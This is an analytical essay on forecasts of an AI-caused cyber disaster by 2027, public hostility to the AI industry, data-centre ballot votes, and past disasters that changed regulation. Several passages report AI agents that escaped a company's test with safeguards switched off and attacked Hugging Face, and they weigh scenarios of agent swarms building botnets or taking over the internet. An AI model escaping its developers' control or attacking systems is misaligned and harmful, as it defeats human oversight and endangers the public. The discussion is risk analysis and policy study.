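Some of the year's most alarming cases involved no successful attack on the public. On 21 October the developers of PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. The Next Web reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026) that security researchers had found the flaws in audits with the help of OpenAI and Google models. AI had helped the defenders first, but word of the flaws leaked before the fixes were ready, and many people feared that attackers would use AI to exploit them before website owners could update.

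TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reported that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. By 26 October, according to SC Media UK, attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass attacks. This was probably the nearest miss of the year. The disruption to well-known websites was brief and came from their owners' caution. If attackers had used the flaws across even a small part of the web in the first few days, the result could have met the test for a major incident.

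The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (5 December 2026) reports that each company, while testing unreleased models, separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Cryptography keeps passwords and payments secret and lets a computer check that it is connected to the right bank. The companies did not name the affected algorithms, are withholding their methods, and said there was no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses do not affect the newer American standards designed to withstand quantum computers.

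The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed that the discovery is new, is valid and concerns algorithms now in use. The Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance. AI contributed more to this discovery than to any of the criminal cases, and the discovery has so far harmed nobody.

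Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to the newer standards in the first half of 2027, and a bank or water utility with old equipment may well need longer. Because two companies found weaknesses independently, others might find them too. Some systems the public relies on could therefore still be exposed between April and October 2027, when the insiders expect a major event.

### Could a swarm take over the internet?

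The best-known forecast in this debate is Amodei's. He wrote on 12 September that within six to 12 months, a more capable version of the swarm that attacked Hugging Face "could be capable of taking over the entire internet". He meant that the agents would build a lasting botnet, and he thought the damage might reach hundreds of billions of dollars. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei and AI whistleblower Jacob Coxon agree* (Ma, 2026) compares this with an interview in which Coxon said he expected AI's capabilities to be "quite scary" within six months to a year.

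Both men were forecasting what AI will be able to do. A disaster also requires that agents attempt one, that they escape their company's control, and that nobody stops them in time. If each of these four conditions had an even chance, given the ones before it, the chance of a disaster would be one in 16. But companies run many tests. If a single test had one chance in 1,000 of ending in a disastrous escape, the chance of at least one in 500 tests would be about 39%. The risk therefore depends heavily on whether companies improve containment after each escape, as OpenAI says it did after the July attack.

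The security specialists whom Sabin quoted three days later raised several objections. One was that the internet consists of many different networks and technologies. Numa Dhamani of iVerify asked what "take over" would mean in practice. Existing botnets are tiny compared with the whole internet. In March, as 字母榜 recounted, American, German and Canadian authorities acted against four botnets that had together infected more than three million devices, mostly cameras, video recorders and routers. That is less than one in a thousand of the billions of devices online.

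This objection is strong against Amodei's wording but weaker against the claim that a smaller event could happen. Rahul Madduluri, a co-founder of the security firm Doppel, told Sabin that agents would need to compromise only a few widely used software providers to have a global impact. The faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024 supports his claim. It reached less than 1% of the world's Windows computers but still grounded flights on several continents.

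Cost was another objection. An ordinary botnet runs on hijacked devices and costs its operator almost nothing, whereas agents need powerful models and computers that can run them, which a home security camera cannot. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute called this "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". But in July OpenAI itself was paying for the computing power. It could have stopped the agents at any time, but did not because it did not understand what they were doing. Agents might also need a powerful model only to break in, and could then leave cheap conventional software to control the machines. The expense makes a huge and lasting swarm less plausible, but it would do less to prevent a short, destructive attack.

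The specialists' third point was that the Hugging Face attack happened in unusual conditions, because OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards to find out how well its models could hack. This is a fair reason not to assume that the finished products customers use will behave the same way. However, companies need such tests to learn what their models can do, and an agent can escape during a test as well as after release. People who misuse open-weight models can also remove the safeguards themselves.

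Sabin observed that Amodei had given few details of how a takeover would happen. The specialists therefore have the stronger argument about a takeover of the entire internet, but they did not rule out the smaller disaster that the companies are said to be planning for. Jack Nelson, security chief of the software company Ivanti, told Sabin that a swarm "does not need to be perfect to be dangerous", and Madduluri thought that persistent swarms could already cause billions of dollars in damage.

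Amodei had described the smaller danger in June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He wrote that Mythos Preview had shown that frontier models are a real risk to cybersecurity and could disrupt the financial sector and critical infrastructure. He added that serious risks from AI acting on its own "may not be far behind". One person using a capable model to attack a badly defended power company would be enough to cause the smaller event, so someone can find the botnet scenario absurd and still think the insiders' forecast is reasonable.

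### How far to trust the insiders

The record of AI forecasts gives some reason to trust predictions by people in the industry. On 24 October the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Superforecasters, who have done unusually well in forecasting competitions, and the general public were furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected too little, while company leaders expected slightly too much.

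Some of the forecasts were much too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they had already reached $100 billion in July. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September. This record weakens the case for dismissing Amodei's view of what AI will soon be able to do on the grounds that AI executives always exaggerate.

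But Todd scored forecasts of progress and revenue more than forecasts of disasters, and skill at predicting those may not carry over to disasters. Company leaders can see next year's models in training and decide how much to spend on them. A disaster also depends on attackers' motives and the state of a bank's or water utility's defences, and an AI researcher may know very little about these. Nobody can have a good record of predicting AI disasters of this size, because none is known to have happened. If company leaders' forecasting record does carry over, their disaster forecasts may also be too high, because Todd found that they erred on the high side.

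The insiders have some relevant private knowledge. An anonymous OpenAI employee told Booth that the Hugging Face attack looked like a big warning shot to outsiders, but that related incidents "have been happening for a while" inside the company. An outsider who knew only of the published cases in July would have underestimated the risk. Yet OpenAI overlooked many of its cases for months, so even its staff had an incomplete record. If the insiders were repeating Amodei's forecast, their estimate adds little to his.

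Their forecast is also easy to confuse with estimates of much worse outcomes. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), Hinton put the danger he fears at 10% to 20%, but said that anyone who offers such probabilities is "just making a wild guess". The same article cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which found that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control. None of this helps much in estimating the chance of an AI-caused power cut next summer, which would need far less capable AI.

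A study by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, which Axios' *AI titans' biggest private fear* (2026) reported in July, gives a more relevant figure. The 272 researchers surveyed estimated a 12% chance that dangerous AI capabilities would produce a catastrophic outcome by 2030. If the risk were the same every year, that would be about 3% to 4% a year. This is far below the chance of more than 50% implied by saying that a major event *will* occur within 12 months.

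Part of the gap may come from definitions, because a catastrophic outcome is probably worse than a city without banking for a day. The researchers almost certainly answered before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, and Todd's scoring suggests that experts tend to underestimate AI. These reasons suggest that the chance of the smaller event is above 4%. The lack of a confirmed case in 2026 is only weak evidence against a high probability. If such events happened once a year on average, 11 months would pass without one about 40% of the time.

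The public evidence is consistent with a chance of anywhere from about one in 20 to one in three that AI will cause a major incident by October 2027. This range is a judgement, and a reader who gives more weight to insiders' private knowledge could reasonably go higher. Misuse seems a more likely cause than runaway agents, because an attacker can choose a target for the harm it would cause, whereas the runaway agents of 2026 were mostly trying to finish a task or get a better score.

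## Whether the public would turn on the AI industry

Curi's word "revolt" could cover hostility in polls, votes against the industry, campaigns that block its buildings, boycotts, lawsuits and violence. Most of these had already happened in the United States by December 2026, before any confirmed AI disaster on the scale that the companies reportedly expect. It is uncertain how much further people would go after such a disaster.

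### Opinion before and after the Hugging Face attack

Between 22 and 28 June, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 American adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Of those surveyed, 52% were more concerned and 9% were more excited. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* shows that the concerned share rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, as ChatGPT spread, and has hardly changed since. Among adults under 30, it has reached 55%, a majority for the first time (Pew Research Center, *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI*, 2026).

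Pew's survey ended about two weeks before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so it can't show whether the attack changed opinion. The best available comparison comes from Quinnipiac University, which asked before and after the attack whether AI would do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. In *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone poll of 1,397 adults conducted from 19 to 23 March, 55% expected more harm and 34% more good. In a second poll, published under the same title on 30 September, 53% expected more harm and 34% more good. The two-point fall is smaller than the March poll's 3.3-point margin of error.

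The attack therefore had no visible effect on answers to this question. That is weak evidence of how the public would react to a real disaster, because the attack did the public almost no harm and many people may not have heard of it. The share expecting harm had risen much more in the year before, from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026, without any comparable incident. Over the same period, the share who thought AI would reduce job opportunities rose from 56% to 70%. Fear of unemployment may explain more of the hostility than fear of runaway agents does.

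Opinion can also move quickly in the industry's favour. According to Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026), 42% of Americans viewed AI favourably and 51% unfavourably in September, but in a survey from 1 to 5 October, 46% viewed it favourably and 45% unfavourably. Republicans moved from an almost even split to 54% favourable and 39% unfavourable. Shortly before the October survey, Trump met AI executives at the White House and praised their self-policing. Nobody has shown that the meeting caused the change, but if Republican voters take their view of AI from Trump, his response to a disaster would affect whether they blamed the industry.

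Other polls also show mostly negative views of AI. An NBC News (2026) poll of more than 7,000 adults, published on 7 September, found that 70% were more worried than excited about AI. In NBC's March poll, 26% of voters viewed AI positively and 46% negatively. Nolan's *Anti-AI sentiment is on the rise* (2026) reports that only the Democratic Party and Iran were less popular. In October, AP's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported that 64% held that view.

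Poll results on the risk of human extinction depend heavily on the wording. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Giella cited a Politico poll in which about two in three Americans saw at least a "moderate" risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. But ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports an October poll with The Washington Post and Ipsos in which only 33% rated the risk of extinction as high, while 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems. Because most Americans already see this second risk as high, they could be quicker to blame AI for a major cyberattack, even before investigators had established the cause.

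Curi predicted that the blame would fall on Amodei, Altman and Trump. Quinnipiac found in September that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, but in Navigator's October survey, 65% were unfamiliar with Altman and 83% with Amodei. That would do little to protect the two executives, because a disaster would make them famous within days. Trump is much better known, and 52% disapproved of his handling of AI. The Democrats would not automatically benefit, since 44% trusted neither party on the issue or were unsure.

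Most people who distrust the industry do not want to abolish it. When Quinnipiac offered four options for the pace of AI development in September, 47% preferred to slow down, while 30% chose the option closest to Sanders' pause, which was to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported the same preference for slowing over stopping. A disaster could produce a majority for a pause by changing the minds of fewer than half of those who now want a slowdown, without winning over anyone who supports the industry.

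### Votes on data centres

Data centres, which house the computers that run AI, have become the main outlet for public anger. Platformer's *Why the tech industry can't keep up with the AI backlash* cites a Gallup survey from May in which 71% of Americans were somewhat or strongly opposed to a data centre in their area, compared with 53% for a nuclear power plant. Nuclear power has had serious accidents, such as Three Mile Island in 1979, and data centres have had nothing comparable, so this kind of opposition evidently doesn't need a disaster.

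On 3 November, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures affecting data centres, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Trapnell (2026), in Newsweek's *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, gave the same total and put 21 of the measures in Ohio. Voters favoured limits in 40 of the 41, according to Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot*. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposed review requirement for certain developments, including data centres.

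A month later, however, Giella wrote in Newsweek that voters in the midterms had helped pass 46 of 47 measures. That total probably includes earlier votes. Montminy (2026), in *Data Centers on the Ballot*, counted 41 measures on 3 November and six decided earlier in the year. If opponents of data centres also won all six of those, they won 46 of 47 over the year. "Pass" is also imprecise, because Bonatesta counted 27 measures that voters approved. In the other 13, opponents apparently won by defeating a proposal that favoured data centres.

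*The Midterms’ Biggest Loser is a Political Lesson* (Slade, Stockton and colleagues, 2026), an article for the advocacy outlet More Perfect Union, reports that 77% of about 266,000 votes in total were for restrictions. That margin is very large, but the electorate was tiny compared with the more than 100 million votes Americans cast in each of the two previous midterms. The places that voted were also not typical, since a town usually holds such a vote because someone wants to build there or because residents have already organised against it.

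The voters' reasons were mostly local. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, attributed the results to anger over utility costs and pollution. In Quinnipiac's March poll, Americans opposed an AI data centre in their community by 65% to 24%. Of the opponents, 72% gave electricity costs as a reason, 64% water use and 41% noise. Quinnipiac offered them only these three reasons, so its figures can't show how many also objected to AI itself. A voter who opposes a data centre because of her electricity bill might not mind the company building it elsewhere.

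### AI in the midterm elections

The Democrats won both chambers of Congress on the same day, but the victory should not be credited to AI, since data centres were not among the top issues for most voters, according to ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026), an Associated Press report. Candidates and their supporters still spent more than $380 million on television advertisements that mentioned data centres, and Democrats outspent Republicans on the subject by more than three to one. Many candidates presented data centres as a cost-of-living issue. Larry Huynh, a Democratic consultant, said the election was about "costs and corruption", because builders had received tax breaks while voters paid higher bills.

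Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reported that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost were AI "boosters" by its own rating of lawmakers' records. This is weaker evidence of a backlash against AI than it looks, because Republicans in Congress averaged 3.64 out of 5 on data centres in the same rating, where 5 is the most favourable, compared with 1.97 for Democrats. In a bad year for Republicans, most of those who lost would be boosters even if no voter cared about AI. A better test would compare Republican boosters with Republican sceptics who defended similar seats.

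The politicians' behaviour is stronger evidence. David Crowley, the Democrat who won the governorship of Wisconsin, first opposed a moratorium on data centres, but came to support one under pressure from his Republican opponent. Data Center Watch, which tracks opposition to such projects, found that 32 of 34 winning candidates for governor supported stronger regulation and 12 supported bans or moratoriums. Two days after the election, OpenAI published new commitments to the communities where it builds. Both parties and at least one leading company acted as if the hostility could hurt them. The winning candidates will be in office if a disaster comes in 2027.

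### Blocked projects, lawsuits and violence

Local campaigns had begun to obstruct the industry well before the elections. Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* cites CNBC's count of 48 data centre projects, worth over $150 billion, that opponents blocked or delayed in 2025. Platformer reported that Data Center Watch counted at least 75, worth $130 billion, in the first three months of 2026. Both counts include delayed projects, some of which will eventually go ahead. The number of organised opposition groups doubled to 833, in 49 states. In Missouri, voters removed half of a city council over a $6 billion data centre, and the project was then blocked.

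These groups would matter after a disaster because they already have members, mailing lists and experience of winning. They also contest decisions that citizens can try to influence by attending a planning meeting in their own town, whereas few can influence how a company in San Francisco trains its next model.

Lawsuits are another form of resistance, but a handful of people can bring one, so they are weak evidence of broader public opinion. Public Citizen and others have sued to halt frontier development, and Nolan described a wave of cases in which plaintiffs blame AI for deaths, including teenagers' deaths.

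Violence has been rare. In November 2025 OpenAI told employees in San Francisco to shelter in place after a man threatened to attack staff there. On 10 April 2026 a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Altman's house. Police arrested a 20-year-old suspect outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. He had written a manifesto warning that AI would cause human extinction. Two days later police arrested two more people after someone fired a gun near the house, but Nolan reported it was unclear whether Altman was the target.

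The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Discovering That the Public Hates It* describes another attack that week. Someone fired 13 shots into the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councilman who had supported a data centre project, and left a note reading "No Data Centers". Gibson and his eight-year-old son were unhurt. Some social media users seemed to enjoy news of the attacks, but people who comment on such posts are a poor sample of the public. A few individuals committed these crimes, so the attacks don't show what most opponents of AI would do. They do give companies a reason to plan for their employees' safety after a disaster, when more people would be angry.

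### Why people keep using AI

A boycott would reduce the number of users, but that number is growing. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* in September, up from just over 800 million in October 2025. Opinion of AI is also more favorable outside the United States. Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* cites Stanford data showing that the share of respondents worldwide who expected AI to do more good than harm rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025.

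But Americans are using AI more while liking it less. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% in April 2025 to 51% in March 2026, the same 11 months in which expectations of harm rose sharply. Navigator found in October that 56% of Americans used AI every week, up seven points from December. Even among people with an unfavourable view of AI, 35% reported using it.

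People can use AI and still think it harms society. In the ABC News poll, 57% thought AI was bad for society, but 50% thought it was good for them personally. Someone who believes both would lose a useful tool by giving up AI, and society would be no different. Many drivers likewise keep driving while supporting limits on car exhaust. Others feel they have little choice but to use AI. Axios described a 20-year-old student who thought she had to learn to use it to compete for jobs, even though this conflicted with her ethics. People can also use AI without trusting it if they check its answers or ask it about unimportant things. In March, 76% of Americans thought they could trust AI's information only some of the time or hardly ever.

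The growth in use is good evidence against a mass boycott but not against a political revolt, because users lose nothing immediately by voting for restrictions. It may still limit how far voters would go. A law that only delayed future models would leave people's current tools alone, while one that switched off existing models would inconvenience more than half the country every week. After a disaster, a revolt would most likely take place in elections and legislatures, while most users kept their accounts.

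### How to measure the reaction to a disaster

None of these polls measured how people behave after a disaster, and people are bad at predicting how they would act in situations they have never experienced. The November outages that Sanders linked to AI could be a closer test than the Hugging Face attack, because they affected the public directly. Giella wrote that sentiment towards AI had dipped since the midterms, but she gave no figures. If Quinnipiac or Navigator repeated its usual question, the results could show whether the outages had shifted opinion when the July attack had not.

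The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* topline report (2026) offers a useful baseline for public opinion. The centre asked 1,330 adults between 17 February and 20 March, and 1,320 between 16 June and 19 July, the same core questions about AI. The later survey ended two days before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, so another round could measure opinion after the disclosure. The centre could also repeat the questions within days of any major incident. Interviewing the same people again would be most informative, because it would show who had changed their minds.

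Researchers could also run an experiment without waiting for a disaster, by randomly assigning people to read one of several realistic news reports about a city that lost power for three days. In one version, the cause would be a company's agents that had escaped from a test. In another, it would be a criminal using an open-weight model, and in a third, an engineer's ordinary mistake. Everyone would then answer the same questions about a pause, their vote and whether they would cancel an AI subscription. The differences between the groups would show how much of the anger was due to AI rather than to the blackout, and whether people blamed AI companies for a crime committed with somebody else's model. The results would probably understate the real reaction, because the participants would not have lived through the blackout.

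## What disasters have done to regulation in the past

Public anger does not reliably become law. According to Maricopa Community Colleges' *Policy Streams and “Windows” of Opportunity*, more than 90% of Americans have supported universal background checks on gun buyers, and support for new gun laws can jump by up to 20% after a mass shooting. But public interest generally fades within a month, and most bills take longer to pass. In 2022 Congress passed a gun law a month after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers in Uvalde, Texas, but the law did not include universal checks. The AI companies are preparing for a much stronger public reaction than mass shootings have produced, and Sanders also relies on the fear of a disaster to move legislators.

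### Policy windows and focusing events

The political scientist John Kingdon studied how health and transport issues reached the agenda in Washington in the late 1970s. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he argued that problems, proposals and politics develop separately, in what he called streams. He rejected the idea that officials notice a problem, experts design several answers and politicians pick the best. Many problems compete for officials' attention at any time. Specialists circulate and revise their proposals for years, often without a particular problem in mind. The politics stream includes the national mood, pressure from interest groups and who holds power.

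A large policy change becomes possible when, within a short period, legislators are worried about a problem, somebody has a workable proposal, and the people in power want to adopt it. Kingdon called such a period a policy window. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), in *Multiple streams analysis*, stress that most windows close before anyone has used them. A disaster directly creates only the worry, and Kingdon thought even that may not last unless the event confirms a fear "already in the back of people's minds". Fear of AI-enabled hacking would probably qualify, since most Americans already rate that risk as high.

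Attention shifts faster than anyone can produce a good proposal, which has to look workable and affordable and be acceptable to specialists, voters and elected officials. Advocates therefore "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand", as Kingdon put it. *The opening of a policy window* (Crossley, 2022) quotes a policy analyst from Kingdon's book who compared them to surfers, who must be ready to paddle before the big wave comes. As a result, legislators may respond to a disaster with a proposal written for a different problem.

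Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) focuses on the disasters themselves, which he called focusing events. They are sudden and fairly rare, they harm a particular place or group or reveal the possibility of greater harm to it, and officials and the public learn of them at the same time. Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that attention led to new policy mainly where organised groups were ready to use it. Seismologists and engineers used each big earthquake to argue for research and safer buildings. No comparable group lobbied about hurricanes, so Congress mostly discussed relief money. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil in Alaska in March 1989, environmental groups and legislators with unfinished bills broke a stalemate of more than a decade over liability for spills, and the Oil Pollution Act became law in August 1990.

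Both theories imply that prepared drafts matter. In Kingdon's theory, attention moves on before anyone can write a proposal from scratch. *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* (Cairney, 2017) makes a similar argument, that it is too late to start work on a solution once attention has arrived. In Birkland's theory, a group that wants to turn sympathy into law needs something specific to ask for.

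These theories are much easier to apply after the fact than in advance. A scholar who knows that a law passed can usually find a policy window, and one who knows that it failed can say that the political conditions were missing. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis counted 334 journal articles that applied Kingdon's framework between 2014 and 2022, but they also cite a review which found that researchers use the same terms for different concepts. The size of this literature is therefore not evidence that the framework predicts well.

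### September 11 and the USA PATRIOT Act

The fastest of the well-known cases is the USA PATRIOT Act, which became law 45 days after terrorists killed almost 3,000 people on 11 September 2001. By 19 September the Justice Department had drafted a bill and explained every section in its *Anti-Terrorism Act of 2001 Section-by-Section Analysis* (2001). According to Doyle's *The USA PATRIOT Act* (2002), the Senate passed its version on 11 October and the House passed its own a day later. The House approved the final text on 24 October, and President George W. Bush signed it on 26 October. The final votes were 357 to 66 in the House and 98 to 1 in the Senate, according to JURIST's *History and Inception of the USA PATRIOT Act*.

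The department could move this quickly partly because it had wanted many of these powers for years. At a hearing on 24 September, recorded in the House Judiciary Committee's *Administration's Draft Anti-Terrorism Act of 2001* (2001), Bob Barr, a Republican from Georgia, asked whether the rush had anything to do with the department's earlier failures to obtain them. He pointed out that the wider wiretap powers and secret searches would apply to all sorts of crime. Michael Chertoff, who headed the criminal division, answered that the department had resisted the temptation to write a wish list and that every provision mattered for fighting terrorism. But the attorney general, John Ashcroft, told the same hearing that there was "absolutely no guarantee" that these powers would have prevented the attacks.

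Congress did change the draft. An older law on spying let investigators get a surveillance order without meeting the stricter conditions for a criminal wiretap if gathering foreign intelligence was "the purpose". The department asked Congress to change this to "a purpose", which would have let investigators use such orders in mainly criminal cases. Congress settled on "a significant purpose". Doyle also describes the sunset clause, under which many of the new surveillance powers would expire at the end of 2005 unless Congress renewed them.

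Judgements of the Patriot Act vary by provision. In 2004 the 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry into the attacks, thought the act's provisions on sharing information between agencies appeared beneficial on balance. The government's best-known use of the act was the bulk collection of Americans' phone records. A federal oversight board found no case in which this collection had made "a concrete difference" to a counterterrorism investigation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Advisory panel calls for end to bulk collection of U.S. phone records* (2014). Congress replaced the programme in 2015 with a narrower one, which produced one significant investigation in four years, according to *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Releases Report* (Setzer, 2020).

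Some of those responsible for the act had second thoughts. Roll Call's *Congress' Surveillance Views Have Changed* (2015) recounts that Jim Sensenbrenner, the Wisconsin Republican who had chaired the 2001 hearing, later sponsored limits on the phone programme. But Congress's failure to review the law in later years may have caused more of the trouble than its haste in 2001. Bendix and Quirk's *Institutional Failure in Surveillance Policymaking* found major failures in how Congress made surveillance policy. Their *Secrecy and negligence* puts much of the blame on Congress's later neglect of the subject, which left presidents free to stretch fairly modest provisions.

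### The 2008 financial crisis and the Dodd–Frank Act

Congress passed two very different laws after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed on 15 September 2008. The first was a rescue. Treasury officials had written a plan for such an emergency in April, nicknamed "Break the Glass", and in September the Bush administration asked for $700 billion to stabilise the banks. The House rejected the bill on 29 September, and share prices had their worst day in years. The House approved an amended version on 3 October, 18 days after Lehman's collapse, with 172 Democrats and 91 Republicans in favour.

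New rules for the financial industry took much longer. The Obama administration published its plan in June 2009, and the president signed the Dodd–Frank Act on 21 July 2010, 22 months after Lehman's collapse. By then, banks had had plenty of time to lobby and cooperation between the parties had mostly ended. Only three Republicans in each chamber voted for the final bill.

One of the act's most important parts was proposed before the crisis. In the summer of 2007 Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor at Harvard, argued in an article that the government should check mortgages and credit cards for safety, as it does toasters. The agency she proposed became the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Warren, who entered the Senate in 2013 and proposed an AI pause in September 2026, is probably the clearest example in Washington of someone who had a proposal ready when a crisis made new regulation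 possible.

Supporters credit Dodd–Frank with making large banks safer, though international rules agreed in the same period also required them to hold more capital. Critics say it burdened small banks, which had done little to cause the crisis. The act also left many decisions to regulators, who had to write nearly 400 detailed rules and missed many of the deadlines. In 2018, when attention had moved elsewhere, Congress exempted many medium-sized banks from the strictest supervision. Silicon Valley Bank, which had benefited from the change, failed in March 2023. The Federal Reserve's review blamed the bank's managers first, but also the looser supervision that followed the 2018 law.

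### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water, and about half the reactor core melted. Little radiation escaped, and later studies found no clear effect on the health of people nearby. The accident is therefore a useful precedent for an AI incident that causes widespread fear but little harm.

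Two weeks later President Jimmy Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. It reported at the end of October, seven months after the accident. Its most important finding was that regulators had concentrated on equipment and on the sudden rupture of a large pipe, and had paid too little attention to small leaks and to the people in the control room. At another plant in 1977 the same type of valve had stuck and operators had made a similar mistake, but a warning from an engineer at the reactor's manufacturer never reached Three Mile Island. The commission debated a moratorium on new construction permits, but no version won a majority.

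Almost no one had a complete reform ready when the Three Mile Island accident happened, but new rules followed within about 18 months because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) already existed and could impose them on every nuclear plant in the country. The NRC issued no new operating licences for almost a year while it studied the accident, then required better training, clearer control rooms and evacuation plans covering roughly ten miles around each plant. AI has no such regulator, so in June 2026 the Commerce Department had to use export controls against Anthropic.

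Few people in Washington had foreseen that the evacuation rule would help state and local officials block a nuclear plant. On Long Island, officials refused to take part in any evacuation plan for the Shoreham plant, which had cost billions of dollars, and it never went into commercial operation. Towns that now fight data centres might use a new federal requirement in a similar way.

The electricity companies also acted themselves. In December 1979 they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants, grades them and shows the grades to the heads of the other companies. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the standard account of the institute, the political scientist Joseph Rees argued that it worked because an accident at any plant would endanger the whole industry, and because the NRC backed it with the power to punish. Emergency shutdowns became much rarer over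 the next two decades, though the new federal rules also contributed. AI companies' reputations also depend on one another, but the companies compete for customers in a way that regional electricity monopolies did not, and no regulator with the NRC's powers backs the accord they signed with Trump.

American utilities ordered about 40 nuclear reactors in 1973 but only two in 1978, the year before the Three Mile Island accident, because demand for electricity was growing more slowly and construction costs were soaring. They then ordered none for almost 30 years. People often credit the accident with ending the growth of nuclear power in America, while Axios' *How the AI backlash could cost investors* says more cautiously that public protest played a role in slowing its adoption. The accident made an existing decline worse, so it is weak evidence of what a disaster would do to an industry whose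 customers and investors are still eager.

### Why cyber disasters have led to so little law

The September 11 attacks, the financial crisis and Three Mile Island are famous partly because so much changed afterwards, so judging from them exaggerates how much disasters usually change regulation. The AI companies reportedly expect the disaster to be a cyberattack, and large computer failures have led to much less regulatory change.

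In September 2017 the credit bureau Equifax disclosed that hackers had stolen the personal data of about 147 million people, after the company failed to install a security fix that had been available for months. Congressional committees held angry hearings, and Warren and Senator Mark Warner proposed large automatic fines for such breaches. Congress did not pass their bill, but it gave consumers the right to freeze their credit files for free, in a few paragraphs of the same 2018 law that loosened the rules for banks. In 2019 Equifax agreed to pay at least $575 million to settle with federal and state authorities, but the United States still had no general law on data security.

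The Colonial Pipeline attack is the closest precedent for the loss of an essential service. On 7 May 2021 criminals locked the company's business computers and demanded a ransom. The company shut down a pipeline that carried about 45% of the East Coast's fuel, and drivers emptied petrol stations across the Southeast. Within three weeks the Transportation Security Administration, which also has authority over pipelines, ordered their operators to report attacks. In March 2022 President Joe Biden signed a law that would require operators of critical infrastructure to report serious incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. These requirements depended on a detailed rule, which the responsible agency failed to finish by its October 2025 deadline. The law was useful, but it covered only reporting and set no standard for preventing attacks.

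The CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024 led to no federal law. Biden withdrew from the presidential election two days after the outage, which illustrates Kingdon's point about how fast attention can move. A House subcommittee questioned a company executive in September, and he apologised.

Several things seem to explain this record. The victims were numerous but scattered, and most lost some time, money or privacy. They formed no lasting organisation like the environmental groups that were already organised when the Exxon Valdez ran aground. Equifax and Colonial were at fault but were also victims of crimes, so politicians could direct part of their anger at hackers. Agencies and courts could respond under existing law, which made a new statute seem less urgent. The two parties had long disagreed about whether a federal data law should override state laws and let individuals sue, so the available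 proposals were ones Congress had already failed to agree on. The same dispute over state laws now divides supporters and opponents of the FRONTIER Act.

For AI, this suggests that the cause of a disaster would matter as much as its size. If an American company's own agents escaped and cut off a city's water, Congress would have a single domestic culprit, much as it did after the Exxon Valdez. If a foreign criminal did the same with a downloaded model, the case would be more like Equifax or Colonial, and legislators might well respond with sanctions and money for cyber defence. If misuse is the likelier cause, a disaster may lead to fewer restrictions on AI companies than they fear.

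### Whether the Hugging Face attack fits

So far the attack on Hugging Face has followed the cyber pattern. Two days after OpenAI disclosed its part, members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act. A full regulatory bill takes longer than two days to write, so the sponsors had probably started before the disclosure. Four and a half months later, neither bill appears to have become law.

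That is slow compared with the PATRIOT Act, but not compared with Dodd–Frank or even the modest law that followed Colonial Pipeline. The attack also lacked most of the features Birkland looked for, because the public lost nothing and the direct victim was another AI company. In Kingdon's terms, legislators had a problem and more than a dozen proposals, but not the political will. The number of proposals may also be an obstacle. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) defines success as the formal adoption of one idea from competing alternatives, and advocates of a kill switch, audits, a pause and a permanent ban are competing for the same few weeks of attention.

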